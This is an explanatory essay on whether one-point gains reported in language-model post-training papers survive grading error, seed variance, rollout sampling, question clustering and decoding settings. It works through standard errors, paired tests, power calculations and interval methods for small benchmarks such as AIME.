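# Whether One-Point Gains in Post-Training Papers Survive Grading Error and Seed Variance

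## How a post-training paper arrives at a one-point gain

Post-training is any training a language model receives after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge, and post-training shapes what the model does with it, such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests, or working through a mathematics problem before answering. New methods appear frequently. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works on one family of methods alone.

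Papers usually support a new method with a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of marking the answers. The new method often leads the old one by about one point, meaning one percentage point, such as 71% against 70%. There is reason to be wary of such leads, because many gains shrank when *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published reasoning models under one protocol.

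### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a question and a good answer, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make each token of that answer more probable. Robert and Qader point out that the model is trained only to continue correct text, so it drifts once it makes a mistake.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older procedure trained a separate reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to increase the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this without a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, minimises −log σ(β(a − b)), where σ is the logistic function. The term a is the log of the ratio between the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under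 a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. The term b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and β controls how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference. Minimising this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), the reward comes from a program or model that checks whether the answer is right, instead of from a reward model. The most common algorithm is GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, called rollouts. GRPO weights each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with positive weights more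 probable and those with negative weights less probable. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### From the training run to the results table

*Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026), a typical case, modifies GRPO to ignore any token whose effect on the update exceeds a fixed limit. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, scores 70.0% when trained with ordinary GRPO and 70.6% with the modified version. The steps that produce such scores can introduce both random error and bias. Random error changes in size and sign each time someone repeats a step, so it averages out over enough repeats. Bias shifts the score in the same direction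 every time, so repetition doesn't remove it.

The first step is a training run, here on about 17,400 competition problems with four rollouts per problem. The training seed sets the order of the data, the initial values of any added weights and the rollouts that the model samples as it learns, so the same recipe gives a different model with each seed. With one run per method, the comparison is therefore between two particular models, although the claim is about two recipes. This training-run error is random. Single runs are easy to find. For example, every reinforcement-learning score in *MGE-PO* (2026), a paper on a variant of RLVR, comes from one run.

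Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive steps. Huang and colleagues report the checkpoint that scores best on the same benchmarks that appear in their results table. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so this choice biases the result upward. In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a checkpoint every ten steps over 400 steps. Their method averaged 50.5% at its best checkpoint and 49.4% at its last, though part of that difference may be a real decline late in training. One rival method scored 46.4% and 45.5%. Selecting the best checkpoint therefore raised both scores by similar amounts, and the effect mostly cancelled in the comparison. It will cancel only when both methods have the same number of checkpoints to choose from and their scores fluctuate equally.

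The next step is to sample answers from the model. A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Papers estimate pass@1, the probability that a single rollout is correct, averaged over the questions, by taking the average over k rollouts per question, written avg@k or mean@k. Huang and colleagues use 16 rollouts for the Qwen3 models; among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, k ran from 1 to 64. When k is small, changing the evaluation seed, which fixes the random draws from a finished model, can move the score on a thirty-question competition by as much as 15 points. This rollout error is random, but the sampling settings can also add bias. Huang and colleagues cut answers off at 8,196 tokens, which puts methods that train a model to write longer answers at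 a disadvantage.

A grader then decides whether each answer is correct. In mathematics, the grader is usually a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Huang and colleagues use one named Math-Verify. In alignment papers, it is more often an LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Both kinds have a false negative rate, the share of correct answers they reject, and a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept. Grading mistakes that affect both models equally are random error. If one model tends to write its answers in a form that the checker cannot read, the mistakes bias the comparison, and the resulting gap in scores looks the same as a difference in ability.

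A benchmark score is the average over the benchmark's questions. Huang and colleagues then average the scores from four benchmarks, weighting each by its number of questions. Question error enters at this step because a benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers might have asked. Another equally good sample would have shown a slightly larger or smaller gain for the new method.

The last step is to subtract the baseline's score, so any error in that score shifts the gain by the same amount in the opposite direction. A baseline that the researchers tuned carelessly, or copied from a paper with different settings, makes the new method look better than it is. In the Qwen3-4B case, the gain is 0.6 points, equivalent to ten of the roughly 1,700 questions in the four benchmarks combined. Nearly half of that gain comes from the smallest benchmark, a set of 230 problems from recent competitions.

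### What one question is worth

The fewer questions a benchmark has, the more each question affects the score. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and AMC'23 consists of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, MATH-500 is a sample from a larger set of competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

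| Benchmark | Questions | One question, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 2.5 |
| AMC, larger version | 83 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 |

AMC has two versions, which can mislead anyone who compares scores across papers. *MGE-PO* and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) both have a column headed "AMC" and report pass@32, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 rollouts. The scores in *MGE-PO* include 72.5 and 90.0, which correspond to 29 and 36 questions out of 40. The scores in *Learning from Hard Prompts* include 78.31 and 86.75, which correspond to 65 and 72 out of 83.

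With several rollouts per question, a score can land between these steps, so a one-point gain on AIME is arithmetically possible, but it may rest on very few answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO scores 10.83% on AIME, and 12.92% after further training with the paper's own method. Those percentages are consistent with 26 and 31 correct answers out of 240, a difference of five answers.

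Researchers who propose new methods still rely on these sets, and on small models. *EPRO* (2026) tests Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on seven mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500, AMC'23 and three years of AIME. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) tests models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on AIME, AMC and GPQA Diamond, and its larger model beats GRPO by 6.2 points on GPQA Diamond. Huang and colleagues report smaller gains over GRPO, between 0.6 and 1.5 points on their four models. Small models are popular because they take little compute to train. Robert and Qader mention a method whose run on Qwen3-1.7B takes about fifteen minutes on four H100 GPUs, so a second and third training seed would add only about half an hour.

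### Standard errors, tests and power

Suppose an old model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly (70%) and a new one 355 (71%), with one rollout per question.

The standard deviation describes how far individual results lie from their average. With each question marked 0 or 1, it is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46, and adding questions does not change it. The standard error describes how far the average would move if one repeated the measurement with fresh questions. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which for 500 questions is 0.46/√500, or 2.0 points. The two are easy to confuse in print. A "± 5" beside an AIME score may be the standard deviation among ten evaluation seeds. The rollout part of the standard error of their mean would then be 5/√10, or 1.6 points.

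A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 66% to 74%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The formula assumes a reasonably large sample, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it understates the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. AIME, AMC'23 and arguably GPQA Diamond fall in that range.

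A significance test estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the two models were equally good. By convention, the gap is significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. A paired comparison, which compares the models question by question, reduces this error because mostly the same questions are hard for both models. If 35 questions are solved only by the new model and 30 only by the old one, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Even so, equally good models would differ by a point or more in over half of such experiments.

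Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference. The minimum detectable difference is conventionally the one that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% probability. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.5 points in the example. A true gain of one point would reach significance roughly one time in ten, and only when chance inflated the measured gain to more than three points. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions if the question-by-question differences have a variance of 1/9 and there is no rollout error. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting one point under the same assumptions takes about 8,700.

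Correction for multiple comparisons accounts for the higher chance of a false positive when many tests are run. Someone who tests a worthless method on seven independent benchmarks at the 5% level has a 30% chance of at least one significant result, gain or loss. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result on any of the seven benchmarks must be significant at the 0.7% level. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public model comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, likewise found 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on the first Open LLM Leaderboard unresolved.

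### The variance of a reported gain

Variance is the square of the standard error, and it is the convenient unit here because the variances of independent errors add. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from sampling the answers, as Miller does, and names training seeds and answer extraction among the further sources of noise. For the difference between two methods, with n questions, k rollouts per question and R training runs per method, the sum is

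Var(gain) = Q/n + S/(n·k) + T/R + G/n

Q is the variance across questions in the true difference between the models, S is the combined rollout variance of both models, T is the combined variance between training runs of both recipes, and G is the variance from scattered grading mistakes. The formula does not include bias, which shifts the gain itself, so a very precise measurement can still be wrong.

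An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose the 1.6 points in the earlier example consist of 1.0 from questions and 1.25 from rollouts, each recipe varies by 1.0 point between training runs, and grading adds 0.5. The squares, counting the training term once for each of the two recipes, sum to 4.8, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Raising k from 1 to 32 nearly eliminates the rollout term but only lowers the standard error to 1.8. Most of what remains comes from training, and further testing can't reduce it because, as Wang notes, a training seed can shift the results on many questions together, whereas rollouts vary independently from question to question. With one run per method, even a benchmark of unlimited size would leave a standard error of 1.4 points and a minimum detectable difference of about four points. The size of the training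 term also can't be estimated from a single run.

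## Error from few questions and few sampled answers

The question and rollout terms in the variance of a gain depend only on the evaluation. Anyone with a finished model can estimate them without training anything and reduce them by running more questions or rollouts. The calculation is simplest for one model's score, and the calculation for the difference between two models builds on it.

### The two parts of the variance

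Let p_q be the probability that a model solves question q on a single attempt. One rollout scores 1 with probability p_q and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p_q(1 − p_q). Averaging k independent rollouts divides that variance by k. The questions also differ from each other. A model may have a p_q of 0.95 on an easy problem and 0.02 on a hard one, and another set of questions would contain a different mix. By the law of total variance, the variance of the observed score on a randomly chosen question is the variance of p_q across questions plus the average variance around p_q. A benchmark score is the average over n questions, so if they are independent,

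Var(score) = (1/n) × [Var(p_q) + mean of p_q(1 − p_q) / k]

Here k divides only the rollout part. Adding questions reduces both parts, while adding rollouts improves the estimate of each p_q but doesn't change which questions were on the test.

With one rollout per question, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) works however difficulty is spread across questions. The split between the parts depends on the model. If it always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, all the variance comes from the choice of questions, and repeated runs on the same test give identical scores. If it has a 30% chance on every question, all the variance comes from rollouts. In Miller's intermediate example, p_q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the question part 1/12 and the rollout part 1/6. Compared with one rollout per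 question, two then remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds.

Suppose a model averages 30% on AIME and the mean of p_q(1 − p_q) is 0.1. The two parts add up to 0.21, so the variance of p_q is 0.11. The table gives the resulting standard deviation of the score, in points.

| Rollouts per question | Same 30 questions each time | Fresh 30 questions each time |
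|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 6.1 |

On a fixed set of questions, going from one rollout per question to 32 cuts the error from 5.8 points to 1.0. When the error also includes variation from the choice of questions, the same increase cuts it only from 8.4 points to 6.1, and more rollouts barely reduce it further.

Miller advises against using temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, to remove the rollout part of the variance. Take a true/false test with p_q again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that always gives its likelier answer gets every question with p_q above one half right and every other question wrong. The question part rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of one ordinary rollout, and averaging over more rollouts can't reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the average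 score. If p_q is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% at temperature zero.

### Repeated evaluations of finished models

Several groups have measured the error from sampled answers by evaluating a finished model many times on the same questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 evaluation seeds each on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH-500. In their text, they give the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high to be a standard deviation here. Since p_q(1 − p_q) is never more than 0.25, sampling on thirty independent questions can't produce a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and a model would reach that limit only if it had a 50% chance of getting each question right.

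The results table in the same paper fits the formula much better. It covers more models, with ten seeds each on AIME'24, and the standard deviations on that benchmark run from 0 to 8.9 points, mostly between 3 and 6. The 15 points are probably a range, the difference between a model's best and worst scores. Among 20 normally distributed scores, the range averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so a model with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically show a range of 15. Someone who took 15 points as the standard deviation would run nearly seven times as many rollouts as needed for a model whose true standard deviation is 5.8.

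A few of the standard deviations in that table are too large for sampling to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe scores 12.0% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three seeds. At that score, independent rollouts on 500 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points. Something else must have changed many answers together between those runs.

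The assumed value of 0.1 for the mean p_q(1 − p_q) closely fits results with eight rollouts per question. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) drew 128 rollouts per question from one checkpoint and divided them into 16 sets of eight. The standard deviation among the 16 scores was 2.0 points on AIME'24, which implies a mean p_q(1 − p_q) of just under 0.1, and 0.9 points on the 83-question version of AMC'23. Pass@8 scores from the same rollouts varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points on AIME'24, because pass@8 reduces eight rollouts to a single yes or no per question.

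Their AMC results also show how one unlucky evaluation can exaggerate a gain. The model's published score was 60.5%, from a single set of eight rollouts per question, while the mean of the 16 sets was 62.3%. A variant trained with an additional reward scored 64.2%, which is 3.7 points above the published score but only 1.9 above the mean, the better estimate. The variant's score also came from one evaluation.

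At avg@32, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.0 points on AIME. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, evaluated three fixed checkpoints with three seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 points. On AMC, which has 83 questions, they found 0.2 and 0.8, while the formula predicts 0.6 from the same assumed value. Three seeds give only a rough estimate. If the measured standard deviation is 1.0, the 95% interval for the true one is about 0.5 to 6.3. The agreement across several checkpoints is therefore better evidence than any single estimate. Gkountouras and colleagues conclude that a difference of a point or less on a 30-question set is within evaluation noise.

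Hochlehnert and colleagues resampled their AIME'24 runs to see how stable an average over one to ten seeds would be, and they recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) recommends at least 64 rollouts and uses 128 for its main results. It describes drawing 512 rollouts per AIME'25 question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and resampling them to imitate smaller evaluations. Scores spread over several points at avg@16 and were still noisy at avg@32.

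Neither recommendation is enough to detect a one-point gain on AIME. With a standard deviation of 5.8 points per run, ten seeds give a standard error of 1.8 points for each model's score and 2.6 for their difference. The minimum detectable difference is then about 7 points, even for a claim limited to those thirty questions. With 128 rollouts per question, it is still about 2 points. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 520 rollouts per question from each model.

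Run-to-run variation is also large enough to reverse rankings. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) recorded 30 independent trials of 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or organising its attempts) across 12 models and 6 tasks. The best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so comparing single runs would rank them wrongly about one time in four. If the scores are roughly normal, a 77% win rate means the true gap is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. About five runs of each strategy would then give the right order 95% of the time, and detecting the gap with the usual 80% power would take about 15. The runs differed even at temperature zero. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) lists hardware, batching and API behaviour as possible causes of such differences.

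### Comparing two models on the same questions

A paper's claim is about a difference, and a paired comparison usually measures it more precisely than the two separate error bars suggest. For each question i, subtract the old model's score from the new model's and call the result d_i. If d is the average of these differences, Miller's paired standard error is

SE(paired) = √[ Σ(d_i − d)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

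The improvement over an unpaired comparison comes from the covariance between the models' values of p_q:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(p_q of the new model, p_q of the old model) / n

The covariance is positive when both models tend to do worse on the same questions. In Miller's example, both models' p_q values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and there is no rollout error. The unpaired variance is then 1/6 divided by n and the paired variance is 1/12 divided by n, so pairing halves the variance. Miller's paper gives the reduction as a third because of an arithmetic error. A reader without the individual answers can still calculate the paired variance if a paper gives both standard errors and the correlation r between the models' question scores. The formula is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B.

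Pairing does not reduce rollout error, because the two models' answers are sampled independently. Rollout error can therefore make up most of the error in a comparison even when it contributes little to the error in either score. For example, CANON, a method from Gkountouras and colleagues, trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a solution reaching the majority answer. They compared it with a variant in which the copy sees a solution checked against the correct answer. The variant led by 0.9 points on AIME'24 at avg@32, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +3.9, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. Rollout error alone would give about 1.4. The two models apparently performed so similarly on each question that nearly all the error left after pairing came from sampling, and more rollouts would have reduced it.

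To calculate how many questions an experiment needs, Miller combines the two kinds of variance. In the notation used earlier for the variance of a gain, where Q is the variance across questions in the true difference and S is the combined rollout variance of both models,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (Q + S/k) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the 80% power. Miller also solves the formula for the minimum detectable difference on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With Q at 1/9 and each model's rollout variance at 1/6, the minimum is 13.2 points with one rollout per question and 7.5 with ten, and it would be 6.6 with unlimited rollouts.

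The formula is easiest to apply when each model answers every question once. Each d_i is then +1, −1 or 0, and the variance of the differences is almost exactly the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models disagree in this way on 10% of questions, detecting one point takes

n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800 questions

With the same disagreement, GSM8K's 1,319 questions can detect a difference of 2.4 points, MATH-500 about 4 and a single AIME about 16.

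Ten per cent is a low rate of disagreement for a hard benchmark. Two independent runs of the same model disagree on a question with probability 2p_q(1 − p_q). On AIME, where the mean of p_q(1 − p_q) is about 0.1, two runs would disagree on 20% of the questions. For two different models to disagree on only 10%, their answers must vary less between runs than answers on AIME do. Xu and colleagues' results on AMC imply a mean of about 0.05 for their model, so two of its runs would disagree on about 11% of the questions.

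More rollouts per question reduce the number of questions needed, by an amount that depends on why the models disagree. If the disagreement comes entirely from randomness in the sampled answers, 16 rollouts per question cut the 7,800 questions to about 490. If the models reliably solve different questions, extra rollouts don't reduce the number at all. A few rollouts per question on a pilot set would show which case applies, because Miller's method uses repeated answers to estimate Q and S separately.

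### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the n questions are independent. That assumption fails when several questions share a source, such as a reading passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage may miss all of them. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as a unit. For a paired comparison, one adds up the deviations d_i − d within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If each model always gets either all or none of a group's questions right, the result is the same as if each group were a single question.

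The correction can roughly triple the standard error. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on public benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. Shared passages don't always matter much. On RACE-H, another reading test, the figures were 0.51 and 0.46.

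In post-training papers, the most common group is one question with its own k rollouts. Thirty AIME questions with 32 rollouts each produce 960 answers. For the model in the AIME table, the error is 1.0 points on the same thirty questions and 6.1 on a fresh thirty. Treating the answers as 960 separate questions gives √(0.21/960), or 1.5 points, which is too large for the first case and far too small for the second. *The Markovian Thinker* uses this pooled formula to explain why small k is risky. For one run on AIME'25 at a score of 22.3%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 7.6 points, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 5.2 for a model with that score. The recommendation in *The Markovian Thinker* doesn't depend on the formula, because the paper's resampling test kept each question's rollouts together.

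Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much grouping related problems increases sampling error on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each grade-school problem from a template. A small mathematics model attempted every variant 64 times, and Qiu then drew many sets of 100 problems from the results. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when the problems were spread over 100 templates and 9.24 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

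The standard formula for this effect multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so ten variants of each of ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. The formula raises an ordinary standard error of 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured value.

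Grouping had a much weaker effect on SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix real bugs from 12 code repositories. There, ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from only two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

How much sources differ can't be estimated reliably from a benchmark that has very few of them. Qiu used the usual fix of resampling whole groups from the test itself, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the intervals to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough for the estimate. The correction worked less well for pass@16, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

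### These thirty questions, or questions like them

Researchers differ on which column of the AIME table to report beside a score. The deviations in Hochlehnert and colleagues' results table come from repeated runs on fixed questions, so they describe how precisely the paper measured performance on that test. Miller instead treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of similar questions. The error bar then has to include the error from drawing a limited set of questions, which raises it from 1.0 to 6.1 points for one model at avg@32.

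Survey statistics has a formula that covers both views. If n questions are drawn from a pool of N and used to estimate performance on the whole pool, the variance from sampling questions is multiplied by (1 − n/N). When the test is the entire pool, this factor is zero and only rollout error remains. When the pool is infinite, the factor is one and Miller's formula applies. Qiu falls in between, estimating scores on a finite pool, such as the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, from a sample of 40. The disagreement is therefore about N, which depends on what the paper claims and can't be settled by statistics.

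There are reasonable arguments for treating the AIME questions as fixed. The contest's writers did not draw them at random from a larger collection, and nobody can say exactly what that collection would contain. The writers also arrange each paper from easy to hard, so two years' papers probably resemble each other more than two random draws would. Treating the questions as random may therefore overstate the error. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that adjusting 40-task samples for difficulty reduced the standard deviation from about 7 points to 5.5, which suggests that balancing a test by difficulty removes some of the question error but leaves most of it.

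The opposing argument is that a new training method is of little use if it only helps on thirty known problems. Results from Gkountouras and colleagues allow both error bars to be compared for the same gain. When they trained CANON on the AIME'24 questions without the answers, it scored 12.1 points above the starting model on those questions. Repeating the evaluation with two more seeds gave gains of 13.0 and 10.2, and the standard deviation across all three gains is about 1.4. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval from 5.3 to 19.8, equivalent to a standard error of about 3.7. This gain is large enough to be significant under either calculation, but a gain of four or five points could be significant when only the seed varies and not when the questions are resampled.

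They also trained CANON on AMC questions and tested it on three years of AIME. The gain over the starting model was 7.0 points in 2024, 2.5 in 2025 and 1.0 in 2026, where they used 29 of the 30 problems. Rollout error in each gain is about 1.4 points, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the fall from 7.0 to 1.0. The choice of questions could explain much of it. Older problems may also have appeared in the models' pretraining data, while the 2026 contest took place too late for that. A reader who saw only the 2024 result and its seed-based error bar would have expected much larger gains in 2025 and 2026.

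A claim that one training method is better than another therefore needs the wider error bar, even though the population of questions behind it is vague. The narrower error bar is still useful as a first check. If a gain could easily disappear when the same two models answer the same questions again, there is no need to ask whether it would extend to new questions.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

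The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average over many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues show that the interval is unreliable when there are few results. If a model gets all thirty questions on a test wrong, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the score were certain. If it gets two right, the interval runs from −2.3% to 15.6%, although a negative score is impossible. With thirty questions, the interval extends below zero whenever the model gets one, two or three right.

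Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true accuracy by simulating evaluations in which it was known. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, also missed the true accuracy too often. Because the bootstrap draws only from those results, a dataset with no correct answers still gives an interval of zero width.

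For one model with one answer per question, better intervals are easy to calculate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method first treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For two correct answers out of thirty, the Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 21.3% and the Bayesian one from 2.0% to 21.4%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, called exact because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, runs from 0.8% to 22.1% and is usually wider than necessary.

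The same distributions can be used to compare two models directly. If one model solves ten AIME questions and another solves nine, the probability that the first is truly better is about 61%, ignoring that both answered the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues also built a paired version, which estimates the two models' accuracies and the correlation between them. In their simulations of small paired datasets, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell well short of the nominal coverage. For grouped questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors worked on small datasets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

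Bayesian intervals depend on the starting assumption, and the simulations drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which could favor it. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, including ones for models that do very well or very badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones. A uniform distribution also includes many accuracies close to 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is weakest, so the ordinary intervals probably fail less badly for a model that scores around 50%.

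Miller recommends the ordinary formula but assumes a large number of questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so the two papers disagree mainly about benchmarks the size of AIME or AMC. At 100 questions the shortfall in coverage is modest, since an interval with 92.5% coverage would need to be only about 10% wider to reach 95%. By contrast, leaving out the error from having few questions makes the error bar six times too small at avg@32 on AIME.

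The simple Wilson and Beta intervals need one right-or-wrong result per question, so they don't apply directly to avg@32. Treating the 960 answers as 960 separate questions would repeat the pooling mistake. The Bayesian model for grouped questions works here if each AIME question is treated as a group of 32 rollouts. It gives each question its own probability of success and estimates how much those probabilities vary, so the interval includes both rollout and question error.

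## Error from decoding settings, software and hardware

A benchmark score depends on the setup as well as the model. The setup includes the rule for drawing tokens, the limit on answer length, the text around each question, and the software and hardware that run the model. Suppose a change of setup shifts a model's average score by some amount. Ignoring random error,

measured gain = true gain + (shift for the new model − shift for the old model)

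Decoding settings, software and hardware usually shift two models' scores by similar amounts if both models run under the same setup, so the shifts mostly cancel. Using different setups can bias the measured gain by several points.

Published scores often come from different setups. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings used to evaluate 21 open models on AIME'24. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the developers used seven named evaluation frameworks as well as their own code.

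### Temperature and top-p

A model gives every possible next token a raw score. The software divides these scores by the temperature and then converts them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

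Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, and then varied top-p in the same way with temperature at 0.8. They used the same nine small models as in their seed tests, all from early 2025. Changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher values of either setting generally gave higher scores.

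Random sampling variation explains part of these swings. Even if the setting had no effect, eleven ten-seed averages on AIME, each with the standard error of 1.8 points calculated earlier, would typically span 6 points, and the widest span among nine models would be about 8. The temperature swing is clearly larger than 8 points, but the top-p swing isn't, so the better evidence for a top-p effect is that scores tended to rise with top-p across models and benchmarks.

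*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found a large temperature effect. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 with greedy decoding and about 54% at temperature 0.7, averaged over 64 rollouts per question. On MATH-500 it scored about 87% and 91%, respectively. Researchers who sampled their own model at 0.7 and ran the baseline greedily could report a four-point gain on MATH-500 even if both models had identical weights.

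Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then fixing them across tasks. This prevents a shared setting from favouring one model, but the tuning should use questions that are not in the test. Picking the best of eleven equally good settings on the AIME test questions would raise a model's score by about 3 points by chance.

### Token limits and prompts

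If a model reaches the token limit before it states its answer, the grader marks the answer wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B greedily on all 1,319 GSM8K questions under different limits. At 256 tokens, 59% of the answers hit the limit and the score was 51.6%. At 512 tokens, 3% hit it and the score was 92.0%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit it and the score was 93.2%. The increase from 512 to 1,024 tokens added 1.1 points, as much as many papers claim for a new training method. Raising the limit to 4,096 did not improve the score and lengthened the average answer only from 290 to 293 tokens, so a generous limit took little extra computation on this benchmark.

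The right token limit depends on the model. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. A shared limit can lower the score of a model that writes longer answers, but by no more than the share of its answers that were cut off. If 3% were cut off, the model lost at most 3 points, because a higher limit could only improve those answers.

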